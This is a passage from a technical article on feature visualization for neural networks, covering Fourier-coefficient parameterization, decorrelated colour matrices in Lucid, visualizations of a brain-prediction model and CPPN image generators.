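The sigmoid also makes the map nonlinear, so the algebra of preconditioning holds exactly only for the steps before it. At mid-grey, where every run starts, the sigmoid's slope is ¼ for all pixels and the algebra is a good approximation. At 95% brightness the slope is about a fifth of that, so the pixel hardly moves. The sigmoid also adds frequencies that were not in its input. It turns a strong coarse wave that reaches black and white into nearly a square wave, so the picture can have crisp edges even if the coefficients for fine waves are small.

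### Scale and wavelength

With a decay power of 1, a wave's scale before the constant factors is $1/f$, which is its wavelength in pixels. The following table gives the scales for waves along one axis of a 128-pixel image. The last two columns are relative to the finest wave.

| Wavelength (pixels) | Frequency | Scale | Gain with plain gradient ascent | Image step with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
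| 128 | 0.008 | 128 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 32 | 256 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The finest diagonal wave has a frequency of about 0.71 and a scale of 1.4, so its gain is half that of the bottom row.

The scales run from 128 to 2, a ratio of 64. Under plain gradient ascent, an equal gradient moves the longest wave 4,096 times as far as the shortest. Nearly everyone uses Adam, though, so the ratio of 64 is usually more relevant.

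Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and the gradient pushes the real part of one coefficient in the same direction at every step. With a ratio of 64, the longest wave reaches an amplitude of 0.1 (before the colour matrix and the sigmoid) after 4 steps, and the two-pixel wave after 256. After 2,560 steps, the two-pixel wave could have an amplitude of 1, which is plainly visible. The scales alone therefore don't keep fine speckle out of a run of this length if the gradient consistently pushes toward it.

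Random shifts make it harder to push high-frequency coefficients consistently in one direction. Moving the image by one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes of a two-pixel wave. If the network responds to that wave only at a particular position on its input grid, as one would expect with strided layers, the gradient for the coefficient keeps changing sign and the steps mostly cancel. The same shift barely affects a wave 128 pixels long. The scales and the shifts therefore complement each other, which agrees with the finding in *Feature Visualization* that combining them improves the pictures further.

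The starting image also passes through the scales, so it already has a $1/f$ spectrum. Waves shorter than four pixels hold about 17% of its power, compared with about 80% in a random start on pixels. At the default settings, however, most of the benefit should come from the scales' effect on the steps, because the starting image is extremely faint. A typical colour value differs from mid-grey by less than one level in the 0 to 255 range, and Adam's first step changes each variable by five times the standard deviation of the initial noise. The noise determines the first gradient, and therefore probably the layout of the picture, but little of it survives in the picture itself.

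### The decay power

The decay power $\alpha$ controls how steeply the scales fall. At $\alpha = 0$ there is no scaling, and the variables are ordinary Fourier coefficients. At $\alpha = 1$, the random start and Adam's steps have equal power in every octave, as photographs roughly do. At $\alpha = 2$, each octave gets a quarter of the power of the octave below it. The ratio of step sizes between the longest and shortest waves in the table then grows from 64 to 4,096 with Adam, and reaches nearly 17 million with plain gradient ascent. Such a run can produce little besides soft blotches in a reasonable time.

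Changing $\alpha$ also changes the overall scale of the image and the optimization steps, which is easy to overlook. On a 128-pixel image, going from 1 to 2 without any other adjustment raises the contrast of the starting image about 60-fold and makes the first steps correspondingly larger. A Lucid notebook that draws random images at decay powers of 1, 1.5 and 2 corrects for this by multiplying the standard deviation by $20^{1-\alpha}$. The notebook gives no reason for the 20, but with this factor a wave 20 pixels long keeps the same strength at every decay power, while longer waves get stronger and shorter ones weaker as $\alpha$ increases. In the notebook's 64-pixel images, going from 1 to 2 makes the longest wave 3.2 times as strong and cuts the two-pixel wave to a tenth of its strength.

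That correction applies to random images. Reducing the initial standard deviation doesn't make Adam's steps smaller, so in an optimization with Adam one would have to lower the learning rate as well. Few people seem to face this problem, since the libraries all set $\alpha$ to 1. Lucent's main image function doesn't offer $\alpha$ as an option, so one has to call the lower-level Fourier function to change it.

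### Published settings and single runs

For the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the program transformed the image before each of its 2,560 Adam steps. It padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

The Lucid tutorial visualizes channel 2 of mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, with two parameterizations, using 512 steps and the default random transformations each time. The score reaches 809 in the pixel basis and 1,191 with the Fourier basis and decorrelated colour, which is 47% higher. Apart from rounding, the two parameterizations can express the same images, so the pixel run had not reached the best available image. It was either slower or heading towards a poorer optimum.

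The tutorial switches on the Fourier basis and the decorrelated colours together, so these runs can't show which one caused the improvement. Two more runs, one with each change alone, would show this, and Lucid has a separate argument for each change, `fft` for the spatial part and `decorrelate` for the colours. But the notebook that reproduces the article's comparisons sets both arguments from a single constant, so it can't separate their effects either. Each score also comes from one run on one channel, and scores vary with the starting noise and the random transformations.

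A higher score does not mean a better picture. In the Lucid tutorial, the score for another channel is 2,420 without any transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with large shifts, rotations and rescaling. The highest score comes from the setting that does least to prevent speckle. Comparing 809 with 1,191 is fairer because both runs use the same transformations, but it measures optimization progress, not how much a person would learn from the result.

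### Style transfer on GoogLeNet

Style transfer, a technique from a neighbouring field, provides a further test of what the change of variables can do. It renders one image, such as a photograph, in the visual style of another, such as a painting. It works like activation maximization, except that the program tries to match activations rather than maximize them. In the version in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, one part of the objective compares the new image's activations with the photograph's, position by position. The other part compares the new image with the painting by how strongly pairs of channels respond together, regardless of position.

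Almost everyone who does style transfer uses a version of VGG, a classifier from 2014, because attempts with other networks consistently gave poor results. Some people thought that VGG, which is very large, keeps information that other networks discard, while others thought that other networks shrink the image too aggressively and lose information about position. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* offers a third explanation. Most modern vision networks have checkerboard patterns in their gradients, which could make the image harder to optimize.

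The accompanying notebook for Lucid tests this on GoogLeNet, with a photograph of Big Ben and van Gogh's *Starry Night*. It takes the style from five layers and the content from one, and runs for 512 steps. With scaled Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours, the style transfer is convincing. In the pixel basis, with the same objective and random transformations, the result still has features of both source images but is clearly worse. A third run, in the pixel basis without transformations, shows obvious checkerboards when enlarged.

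This is good evidence against the first two explanations, at least as complete accounts. The network and the objective were the same in both runs, so if GoogLeNet had discarded the information that style transfer needs, a change of variables could not have restored it. The network had kept that information, but the pixel basis made it hard to use.

The evidence for the checkerboard explanation is less direct, though the mechanism makes sense. GoogLeNet's first layer moves a filter 7 pixels wide across the image in steps of 2, so along each axis, pixels alternately fall under three and four positions of the filter. Some pixels therefore have more routes into the network than their neighbours, and the gradient has the same pattern. VGG, by contrast, shrinks the image by merging separate 2 × 2 blocks, which cover every position exactly once. In the Fourier basis, a pattern that repeats every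 2 pixels has a scale of 2 and one that repeats every 8 pixels has a scale of 8, so the scales weaken the finest checkerboards most. But the experiment didn't vary the checkerboards. If something else had made the optimization slow, it might have improved just as much, and the comparison again changed the spatial basis and the colours together. The evidence also comes from one network and one pair of images, which a person judged by eye.

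### Later versions of the recipe

The formula has changed very little since 2017. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) concerns classifiers in which a known class has absorbed a hidden extra class. After its detector flags a suspicious class, the method synthesizes an image to give a person some idea of what the hidden class looks like. The method uses the same scales, with the same lower limit on frequency and an adjustable decay power, because optimizing pixels directly often produced hard-to-interpret patterns.

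*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) applies the recipe to networks in which each patch of an image takes its own route through a set of modules. The program records the routes for a photograph, then searches for an image whose patches would take the same ones. For photographs of a hummingbird and a spaniel, the overall shape of the animal appears once the objective includes the seventh routing decision. The paper's scales depend on the larger of a wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies instead of the length of $k$, so diagonal waves get slightly larger scales. The paper says the scaling lowers the effective learning rate for high frequencies, which is accurate for Adam. It also uses random transformations, colour shifts, noise that fades over the 2,048 steps and a total variation penalty.

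The published algorithm in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* takes plain gradient steps on Fourier coefficients without scaling them, which is equivalent to plain gradient ascent on pixels. The paper nevertheless presents optimizing Fourier coefficients as inherently suppressing high-frequency artifacts. If the program follows the published algorithm, the smoothness of the paper's images must come from something else, probably the random shifts, rotations and resizing in the same loop.

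### Visualizing a model of the brain

Fourier coefficients let neuroscientists search for the images that most activate each region of a model that predicts brain activity, without using a generator network. Earlier work usually used one, which leaves it unclear whether a face in the image came from the region or from the generator. Bladon and Bent (2026) make this argument in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* and try feature visualization without a generator.

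Meta's TRIBE v2 model predicts fMRI signals, which track blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity, at about 20,000 points on the surface of the cortex. It takes its visual input from two layers of V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer network trained on video. Bladon and Bent left both networks unchanged and optimized a still image, which they repeated to fill V-JEPA 2's 64-frame input. They chose seven regions with preferences already known to neuroscientists so that they could check the results.

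The program in this study uses a 64 × 64 Fourier spectrum for a 256 × 256 image and fills the rest of the spectrum with zeros before the inverse transform. A 64 × 64 spectrum contains waves with at most 32 cycles across the image, so the shortest wave along an axis is 8 pixels long. Scaling by $1/f$ only slows the growth of fine waves, while zero-padding removes them altogether, except for those that the sigmoid adds later. The program has about a sixteenth as many coefficients to adjust as it would with a full spectrum, and the main experiment cuts that number by another factor of three by working in greyscale. The paper doesn't describe any $1/f$ scaling within the grid.

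The program minimizes

$$\mathcal L = -\,\bar y_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\bar y_{\text{rest}} + \lambda\,\|S\|^2,$$

where $\bar y_{\text{target}}$ is the mean predicted activity in the chosen region, $\bar y_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean over the rest of the cortex, and $S$ is the spectrum. The second term, with $\beta = 1$, is there because images optimized for one region alone tended to excite many others too. The third is a penalty with $\lambda = 0.001$, the smallest weight at which Bladon and Bent saw less fine texture. If the spectrum really has no scales, this penalty treats all waves alike, so it limits contrast in general more than fine detail in particular.

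They ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starts per region, using the same settings for every run. The activations below are in standard deviations of the predicted signal and come from the highest-scoring start for each region.

| Region | Known preference | What the images contain | Activity in target | Most active of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 | V1 |
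| V2 | Contours and textures | Similar, with slightly more junctions | 0.138 | V1 (0.158) |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Similar patterns at a larger scale | 0.179 | V4 (0.251) |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, colour | Curves two to three times as large as V1's patterns | 0.292 | V4 |
| MT | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 | MT |
| FFA | Faces | Eyes, noses, mouths and jaws | 0.339 | FFA |
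| PPA | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | PPA |

Perhaps the most interesting result is for MT, a region that responds to movement. Although a still image has no movement, all five starts led to streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. This pattern is plausible, because people's motion areas also respond to still photographs that imply movement. The streaks can't show whether the model has also learned a preference for real motion. The face region also gave a fairly clear result. The images for PPA contain straight lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes or architecture.

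The early regions are harder to tell apart. The paper lists V3 as the only region whose image excites another region more than its target, but by its own figures the same is true of V2. Images for V1 and V2 can't always be told apart by eye, and the increase in scale from V1 to V4 is a trend across the whole set.

There are two other reasons for caution. The people who described the pictures knew which region each one was for, and it's much easier to find a nose in a picture when looking for a face. Bladon and Bent also disclose that they replaced one of the five face pictures in their main figure with the clearest face their program had ever produced. They note that the picture with the highest activation is not always the most recognizable, and recommend choosing examples by inspection. Choosing them this way is reasonable for illustration, but it makes the pictures weaker evidence. A better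 test would be to give the unselected pictures to people who don't know the targets and ask them to match each one to a region.

The optimized face picture also excites the model's face region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a real face (0.339 against 0.080). The comparison used only one photograph, but the large gap suggests that optimization produced something beyond an ordinary face, as it often does with classifiers.

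In the study, starting with the full 256 × 256 spectrum gave a selectivity ratio (the face region's activity divided by the mean activity of the other regions) of 3.59. Starting at 64 × 64 and enlarging the spectrum to 128 and then 256 raised the ratio to 13.33. Bladon and Bent suggest that the optimizer settles on an overall structure while only coarse waves are available, and then has less opportunity to exploit fine texture. In optimization terms, the early stages determine the basin of attraction. In greyscale, the three-stage schedule was not clearly better than staying at 64 × 64 for the whole run, so they used the fixed resolution.

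The direction of this result is believable, but the ratio is unstable. Predicted activity can be negative, so regions can cancel each other out in the denominator. In the main greyscale run, the other six regions average only about 0.006 for the face picture, which would make the ratio about 55. A tiny change in one of these regions could double the ratio or turn it negative. The increase from 3.59 to 13.33 may therefore reflect the other regions as much as the face region.

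Using three colour channels instead of one raised the activity in the face region only from 0.339 to 0.343, but it gave the picture a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent attribute this to the larger number of variables, which gives the optimizer more ways to raise the score without drawing a better face. Unless the sigmoid produced it, the texture can't be the usual speckle of one or two pixels, because the spectrum contains no waves that fine. Removing the finest waves evidently leaves some patterns that activate a network but mean little to a person. The standard recipe has similar trouble on other large recent networks, which motivated the later method of optimizing only the phases.

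All of these results concern a model's predictions, but Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, also showed their pictures to people in a scanner. They predicted fMRI responses from 21 layers of Inception V3, an image classifier, and optimized Fourier coefficients for 2,500 steps to maximize the predicted response of a region. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more strongly to pictures made for them than to pictures made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one participant, and only for the face region in the other. When they made pictures from the average of four people's models and showed them to four other people, the difference was significant for V3, the face region and a region that responds to bodies.

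## Decorrelated colour

The Fourier basis treats red, green and blue as three separate grey images. Filling each with independent random noise produces a rainbow-coloured cloud. In a photograph, however, the three channels are nearly copies of one another. Lucid's recipe accounts for this similarity by using the matrix $M$ to turn three uncorrelated colour variables into red, green and blue.

### Why the three colours vary together

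The main reason is that brighter light raises all three values, whatever the colour of the surface, as the graphics programmer Wronski explains in a blog post on compressing video game textures. A second reason, given in *Commutativity of spatiochromatic covariance matrices in natural image statistics* (Jiang, Bigot and Provenzi, 2020), is that the three types of cone cell in the human eye respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths. The colour filters in cameras overlap too.

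The Fourier transform can't remove this correlation, because it never combines one colour with another. If the green channel were an exact copy of the red one, every wave would have the same coefficient in both. More generally, let $z_R(k)$ and $z_G(k)$ be the red and green coefficients of wave $k$, after subtracting the mean. The convolution argument for grey images then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_R(k)\,\overline{z_G(l)}\big] = \begin{cases} N\,\hat c_{RG}(k) & \text{if } k = l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

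where $\hat c_{RG}$ is the Fourier transform of the covariance between red at one pixel and green at another. Different waves are uncorrelated even across colours, but the same wave in two colours is not. What remains is a separate 3 × 3 covariance matrix for each wave.

Each wave could need its own colour transformation, but Lucid uses one for all of them. This is exact only if the waves' 3 × 3 matrices share the same eigenvectors. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of this condition on 701 unprocessed photographs by measuring how the covariance between colours falls as two pixels move apart. They found an exponential decay for distances from 70 to 280 pixels, with rates from 0.00210 per pixel (blue with blue) to 0.00229 (red with blue). If the rates were identical, all the matrices would be multiples of a single one and the condition would hold. The spread is only 9%, so one transformation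 should work well for coarse structure. But the fit excludes distances below 70 pixels, and Wronski notes that colour varies more smoothly than brightness in natural images. An ideal transformation would therefore weaken colour further in the finest waves.

Some evidence also suggests that these colour variables suit networks as well as photographs. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) analyses convolutional networks that learn to recognize altered copies of the same image. The theory predicts that such networks will learn wave-shaped filters, each in one of the three uncorrelated colours. Experiments on the photo collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 support this prediction.

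### Lucid's colour matrix

Lucid's code contains the matrix as nine fixed numbers, which describe the colours of ImageNet. If $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the optimizer's three colour variables at a pixel, then

$$\begin{aligned} \text{red} &= 0.26\,u_1 + 0.09\,u_2 + 0.02\,u_3,\\ \text{green} &= 0.27\,u_1 - 0.05\,u_3,\\ \text{blue} &= 0.27\,u_1 - 0.09\,u_2 + 0.03\,u_3. \end{aligned}$$

The coefficients are the entries of $M$, with a zero where $u_2$ is missing from green. Its rows correspond to red, green and blue, and each column shows how one variable changes them. The first variable raises all three by nearly the same amount, so it controls lightness. The second raises red and lowers blue. The third raises red and blue and lowers green, which moves the colour from green towards magenta.

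Much smaller collections give almost the same axes. Jiang and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Ohta, Kanade and Sakai, who computed the colour covariance of eight photographs one at a time. In each, the uncorrelated combinations were approximately the average of the three colours, red minus blue, and green minus the average of the other two. Lightness comes first because the covariance matrix has only positive entries. Such a matrix has exactly one eigenvector with all positive entries, and that eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue. The other two are perpendicular to it, so each contrasts some colours with others. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) confirms the order of these two for ImageNet, where the blue–orange direction explains more variance than the green–violet one.

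Multiplying $M$ by its transpose gives the covariance matrix of the colours:

$$MM^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0761 & 0.0692 & 0.0627\\ 0.0692 & 0.0754 & 0.0714\\ 0.0627 & 0.0714 & 0.0819\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal holds the variances, which correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.28 for each colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is about 0.91 for red and green, 0.79 for red and blue, and 0.91 for green and blue.

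The columns of $M$ are perpendicular up to rounding error, so their squared lengths, 0.2134, 0.0162 and 0.0038, are the variances in the three directions. Lightness accounts for 91% of the total variance, red against blue for 7%, and magenta against green for less than 2%. Because a linear change of variables multiplies the gradient by $MM^\top$, the variances are also the gains under plain gradient ascent, in the ratio 56 to 4 to 1. The 56 is approximate because the entries in the third column have only one significant digit, and any value between about 40 and 80 would fit them. With Adam, which removes one of the two factors of $M$, the ratio is about 7.5 to 2 to 1.

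### A red step becomes a lighter one

Suppose the gradient at some pixel is $g = (1, -0.3, -0.3)$, so that the score rises with more red, less green and less blue. In the pixel basis, plain gradient ascent moves the pixel in exactly this direction, towards a saturated red. In Lucid's variables, the program first converts the gradient:

$$M^\top g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 - 0.081 - 0.081\\ 0.09 + 0.027\\ 0.02 + 0.015 - 0.009 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.098\\ 0.117\\ 0.026 \end{pmatrix}.$$

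The three colour variables then change in these proportions, and $M$ converts the change back to red, green and blue:

$$M M^\top g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.037\\ 0.025\\ 0.017 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Green and blue go up, although the gradient is negative for both. The pixel gets lighter and slightly orange. Lightness makes up about 5% of the energy in the original gradient and 91% in the final step. The score still rises, because the extra red raises it more than the extra green and blue lower it.

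For a gradient with no lightness in it, such as $g = (1, 0, -1)$ (more red and less blue), the step is $(0.013, -0.002, -0.019)$. This is still a strong colour change, but the step is only about a thirteenth as long as the one for a grey gradient of the same length.

The contrast is even sharper with Adam, which in its memoryless form changes every variable by the same amount, up or down. In the pixel basis, this leaves eight possible colour steps: towards white, black, or fully saturated red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. The gradient $(1, -0.3, -0.3)$ produces the same step as $(1, -1, -1)$, pure red. Lucid's variables also allow eight steps, one for each way of adding or subtracting the three columns of $M$. In every row of $M$, the first entry is larger than the other two combined, so each step either lightens all three colours or darkens all three. The example gradient now gives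 $(0.37, 0.22, 0.21)$, a pale red. With Fourier variables, the same is true of each wave's coefficients. Part of the benefit of decorrelated colour may therefore come from avoiding the saturated steps that Adam takes in red, green and blue.

### Cholesky or singular values

According to *Feature Visualization*, its authors measured the correlation between colours in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition to remove it. That decomposition writes a covariance matrix as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above the diagonal. For Lucid's covariances, it gives

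$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.11 & 0\\ 0.23 & 0.13 & 0.12\end{pmatrix},$$

which is clearly not the matrix in the code. A programmer pointed out the mismatch on the forum Stack Overflow, in *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, and noted that the code's name for the matrix includes "svd", for singular value decomposition. For a covariance matrix $C$, this decomposition has the form $C = USU^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular axes of length one, and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the variance along each. Taking $M = U\sqrt S$ gives $MM^\top = C$ and perpendicular columns, as in Lucid. An answer on the forum proposes this formula. One participant, Alexander Chebykin, also computed a covariance matrix from data and found that it matched Lucid's numbers up to a constant factor.

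The article and the code therefore use different square roots of the same matrix. Thoma notes in a blog post that any matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = C^{-1}$ whitens the data. Both $L^{-1}$ and $M^{-1}$ satisfy this condition, and any two solutions differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The choice of matrix makes no difference with plain gradient ascent, because the step depends on $M$ only through $MM^\top$. It doesn't affect the random start either, because rotating independent Gaussian noise of equal variance leaves its distribution unchanged. It does matter with Adam. For the gradient $(1, -0.3, -0.3)$, the memoryless step with the Cholesky matrix is $(0.28, 0.14, -0.02)$, a strong orange, whereas Lucid's matrix gives a pale red. The Cholesky variables also depend on the order of the channels. They are a warm near-white, a cyan and a pure blue when red comes first, and would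 be three other colours if blue did.

Chebykin arrived at a third square root, $U\sqrt S\,U^\top$, and thought that the extra factor $U^\top$ was probably irrelevant. That is right for plain gradient ascent, but following the article's text with Adam will not produce quite the same pictures as Lucid, even with perfect statistics. The singular value version seems better for Adam, because it gives lightness its own variable and doesn't favour any channel.

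### Rescaling and the sigmoid

Before using $M$, the code divides it by the length of its longest column, 0.46. Participants on Stack Overflow could only guess why. After this division, a unit change in the lightness variable moves the colour by a distance of 1, the same as a unit change in a single red, green or blue value. Unit changes in the other two variables, which alter hue, move it by only 0.28 and 0.13.

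Dividing by one number preserves the ratios between the gains but sets the overall step size. With Adam and the same learning rate, switching the matrix off makes the typical change in colour about 1.7 times as large, so a fair comparison would have to correct for that.

The sigmoid must come last, as it does in ryanholbrook's code, because it guarantees valid colours. If the program applied the sigmoid before the rescaled matrix, no green value could exceed 0.58 and some colour values would be negative.

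However, this order makes the colour correlations inexact. Lucid applies its matrix to values before they pass through the sigmoid, although the matrix describes the colours of finished photographs. The correlations carry over near mid-grey, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, but not in much lighter or darker areas. If the red input is 1 higher than the blue input, the final red and blue values differ by 0.24 around mid-grey but by only 0.11 around a brightness of 88%. Very light and very dark areas therefore come out greyer than the matrix alone would make them. Applying the inverse sigmoid to the photographs before measuring their covariance would be more exact, but pure black and white would need special treatment because the inverse sigmoid sends them to infinity.

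The average colour doesn't match ImageNet exactly either. An input of zero gives 0.5 in every channel, while the ImageNet averages in the same file are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue. The average ImageNet colour is a little darker and warmer than the program's starting grey.

### Pictures with and without the matrix

Before anyone proposed this solution, *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015) reported that optimized images had an unnatural overall colour. The paper attributed this to the network's weak response to low frequencies, which allows many equally good images with different colours. In one demonstration, six pop-art-style pictures with completely different colour schemes produced activations that differed by less than 1% in one of the network's later layers.

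This result helps explain how a change of variables can improve colour. If the network responds almost equally to different colour schemes, the objective doesn't determine the colours, so they depend on the starting image and the path the optimization takes. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* added a penalty that pulled patches of the image towards similar patches from real photographs. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) instead started the ascent from an average of several images, which gave more realistic colours. Lucid's matrix changes the path, using only nine numbers and no photographs at run time.

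If red, green and blue are independent and have equal variance, lightness accounts for a third of the variance in a random image and differences between colours for two thirds. With Lucid's matrix, lightness accounts for 91%. Random images therefore change from multicoloured clouds to mostly grey ones with faint tints, even before any network is involved.

There is much less evidence from finished visualizations. *Feature Visualization* compares the directions of steepest descent before and after decorrelating the colours, but its comparison of finished pictures also changes the spatial basis, as does the one in the Lucid tutorial. The introductory guide to Lucent includes code that visualizes one channel of GoogLeNet with pixels, then with the Fourier basis, then with the Fourier basis and decorrelated colours, so the last two runs differ only in the colour matrix. The guide says the Fourier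 basis reduces grain, but it doesn't discuss the colours or give any scores. Even a clear difference between the last two runs would come from a single channel, and it could be partly due to the matrix changing the overall step size.

The main support for the matrix is therefore the statistical argument and the experience of people who use it. Both seem reasonable grounds for a default setting, but neither shows how much of the improvement in the published pictures comes from decorrelating colour.

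### Units that detect saturated colours

The matrix is invertible, so the program can still produce every colour, but saturated colours take longer to reach. The table shows roughly how many steps it takes to bring every channel of a single mid-grey pixel to 5% or 95% of full brightness, assuming Adam moves each variable by 0.05 per step in whichever direction is needed.

| Target colour | Steps with red, green and blue variables | Steps with Lucid's colour variables |
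|---|---|---|
| White or black | 60 | 100 |
| Red or cyan | 60 | 360 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 360 |
| Green or magenta | 60 | 730 |

The Fourier scales change how quickly each wave is optimized, but they leave the ratios between colours unchanged. A run of 512 steps, a common length, is too short to reach a fully saturated green even if the gradient pushes towards it throughout. A unit that detects bright green may therefore appear to prefer a duller green than it does. The smoother picture would then be misleading, as it would be when a frequency preconditioner weakens fine stripes.

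This probably matters, because networks seem to rely quite a lot on rare colours. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* measured how the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard classifier, changes when one colour channel is missing. Replacing green with the average of red and blue lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 62.1%. This removes the contrast between green and magenta, the direction with less than 2% of the colour variance and the smallest gain in Lucid's matrix. Some of the drop may reflect the unfamiliar look of the altered images rather than missing information. Even so, how much a colour varies in photographs is a poor guide to its importance for the network.

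Neither *Feature Visualization* nor Lucent's documentation tests the matrix on units that detect saturated colours. A simple check would be to visualize such a unit with and without the matrix, using matched step sizes, and then continue each run in the other set of variables. If the dull green turned bright after the switch, the matrix had only delayed the brighter colour.

### Images unlike ImageNet

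A single matrix describes an average over many photographs, and individual images can differ greatly from it. Wronski found much weaker correlations between the channels in a picture of people in brightly coloured clothes on a boat than in one of foliage. Jiang and colleagues removed 31 pictures with large areas of clear sky from their collection because the colours in such pictures have a different covariance structure.

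The differences could be larger for a network that learned from another kind of image. In microscope images of stained tissue, the dyes determine most of the colours. Satellite images may include infrared, and a 3 × 3 matrix can't handle a fourth channel. The colour covariances may also be negative, and then the theorem that puts lightness first no longer applies. Lucid's numbers would still allow every ordinary colour for such images, but they would speed up and slow down changes in the wrong colours. *Feature Visualization* and Lucent's documentation don't include tests on medical or satellite images either.

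The remedy, which takes little computation, is to measure the colour covariance of the network's own training images and take its square root with the formula from Stack Overflow. For a network trained on X-rays, with the same grey value in all three channels, the two hue variances would be zero. The formula adds a tiny constant to each variance, so the hue variables would still exist but hardly change, which is appropriate because any tint in the picture would be meaningless. A more direct way to avoid tint is to remove colour from the variables altogether, as in the greyscale pictures for the brain model TRIBE v2.

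The blog post *Feature visualisation* (admor, 2018) recomputed the axes from CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, but its code leaves out the square root of the variances and extracts only the axes' directions, each with length one. A matrix of perpendicular columns of length one is a rotation, so the variables it produces are uncorrelated but still have unequal variances. $MM^\top$ is then the identity, so plain gradient ascent would take the same steps as in red, green and blue. With Adam the rotation would have some effect, but lightness would no longer move faster than the other two directions.

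## Images drawn by small networks

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position. The program adjusts the network's weights instead of adjusting the picture directly. A CPPN cannot produce most images, whereas the Fourier basis and the colour matrix allow any image and change how quickly the program reaches it.

### From coordinates to colours

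Kenneth Stanley developed CPPNs in 2006 and 2007 to imitate the patterns of living things without simulating their growth. An embryo first lays down chemical gradients that serve as coordinate axes, and later derives finer axes from them. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, Stanley argued that simple functions can produce such axes directly. A Gaussian of the left-right position peaks in the middle, which gives a symmetric body, and a sine of the head-to-tail position repeats, which gives segments. Functions can also feed into each other, so that a sine of a Gaussian, for example, gives two mirrored sets of segments.

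Stanley evolved these networks with an algorithm that added functions and connections at random, while a person chose the pictures whose networks would produce the next generation. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* instead keeps the structure of the network fixed and trains its weights by backpropagation. The gradient runs from the unit under study to the image, as usual, and then to the weights of the CPPN.

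Lucid's CPPN has eight hidden layers of 24 channels, and Lucent has the same defaults. The inputs $x$ and $y$ run from $-\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt3$, which gives them a standard deviation of 1. After each hidden layer, a "composite" activation function turns every value $a$ into two numbers, $\arctan a$ and its square, and divides each by a constant that keeps its typical size near 1. Every layer after the first therefore has 48 inputs. The last layer produces red, green and blue values, and a sigmoid keeps them between 0 and 1.

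Counting one bias per channel, the first layer has $24 \times 3 = 72$ parameters, each of the other seven hidden layers has $24 \times 49 = 1{,}176$, and the output layer has $3 \times 49 = 147$:

$$72 + 7\times 1{,}176 + 147 = 8{,}451.$$

A square image 224 pixels wide has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ colour values, about 18 times as many as this CPPN's 8,451 parameters. The images it can draw therefore form a set of at most 8,451 dimensions in a 150,528-dimensional space, and almost every possible image lies outside that set.

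The picture has no fixed size, because a CPPN is a function of position. Lucid's example code optimizes an image at 224 pixels and then evaluates the same network on a grid of 400 or 800. The larger picture contains little new detail, although Stanley describes this property as storing patterns at infinite resolution. Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, compare it to vector graphics, which stay clean when enlarged but gain no detail. The classifier never scored the colours between the original pixels, so they are the CPPN's interpolation and not evidence about the unit.

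### Why the pictures are smooth

Lucid's CPPN examples use no random shifts, no penalty and no frequency scaling, which leaves the CPPN itself as the source of their smoothness. Part of the explanation is that each weight affects the whole picture. Its gradient is a sum over all the colour values $x_p$:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} = \sum_p \frac{\partial x_p}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p}.$$

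If the image gradient alternates in sign from pixel to pixel while the weight's effect varies slowly across the picture, the terms in the weight's gradient nearly cancel. The weight then hardly changes, even if speckle would strongly activate the network being visualized.

For small steps of plain gradient ascent, the resulting change in the image is

$$\Delta x_p = \eta \sum_q K(p,q)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_q}, \qquad K(p,q) = \sum_w \frac{\partial x_p}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial x_q}{\partial w}.$$

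The matrix $K$ plays the role of $AA^\top$ in a linear change of variables, but it changes with the weights. It has at most 8,451 nonzero gains, so at any moment at least 94% of the directions in a 224-pixel image have a gain of exactly zero. The first step is much more restricted because Lucid sets the output weights to zero, so every run begins with a plain grey image and no gradient gets past the output layer. In each of the three colours, that step can only add a combination of 48 fixed, smooth patterns and a uniform shift, which makes 147 directions in all. This fits the observation in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* that only major patterns are visible early in a run and fine details emerge later.

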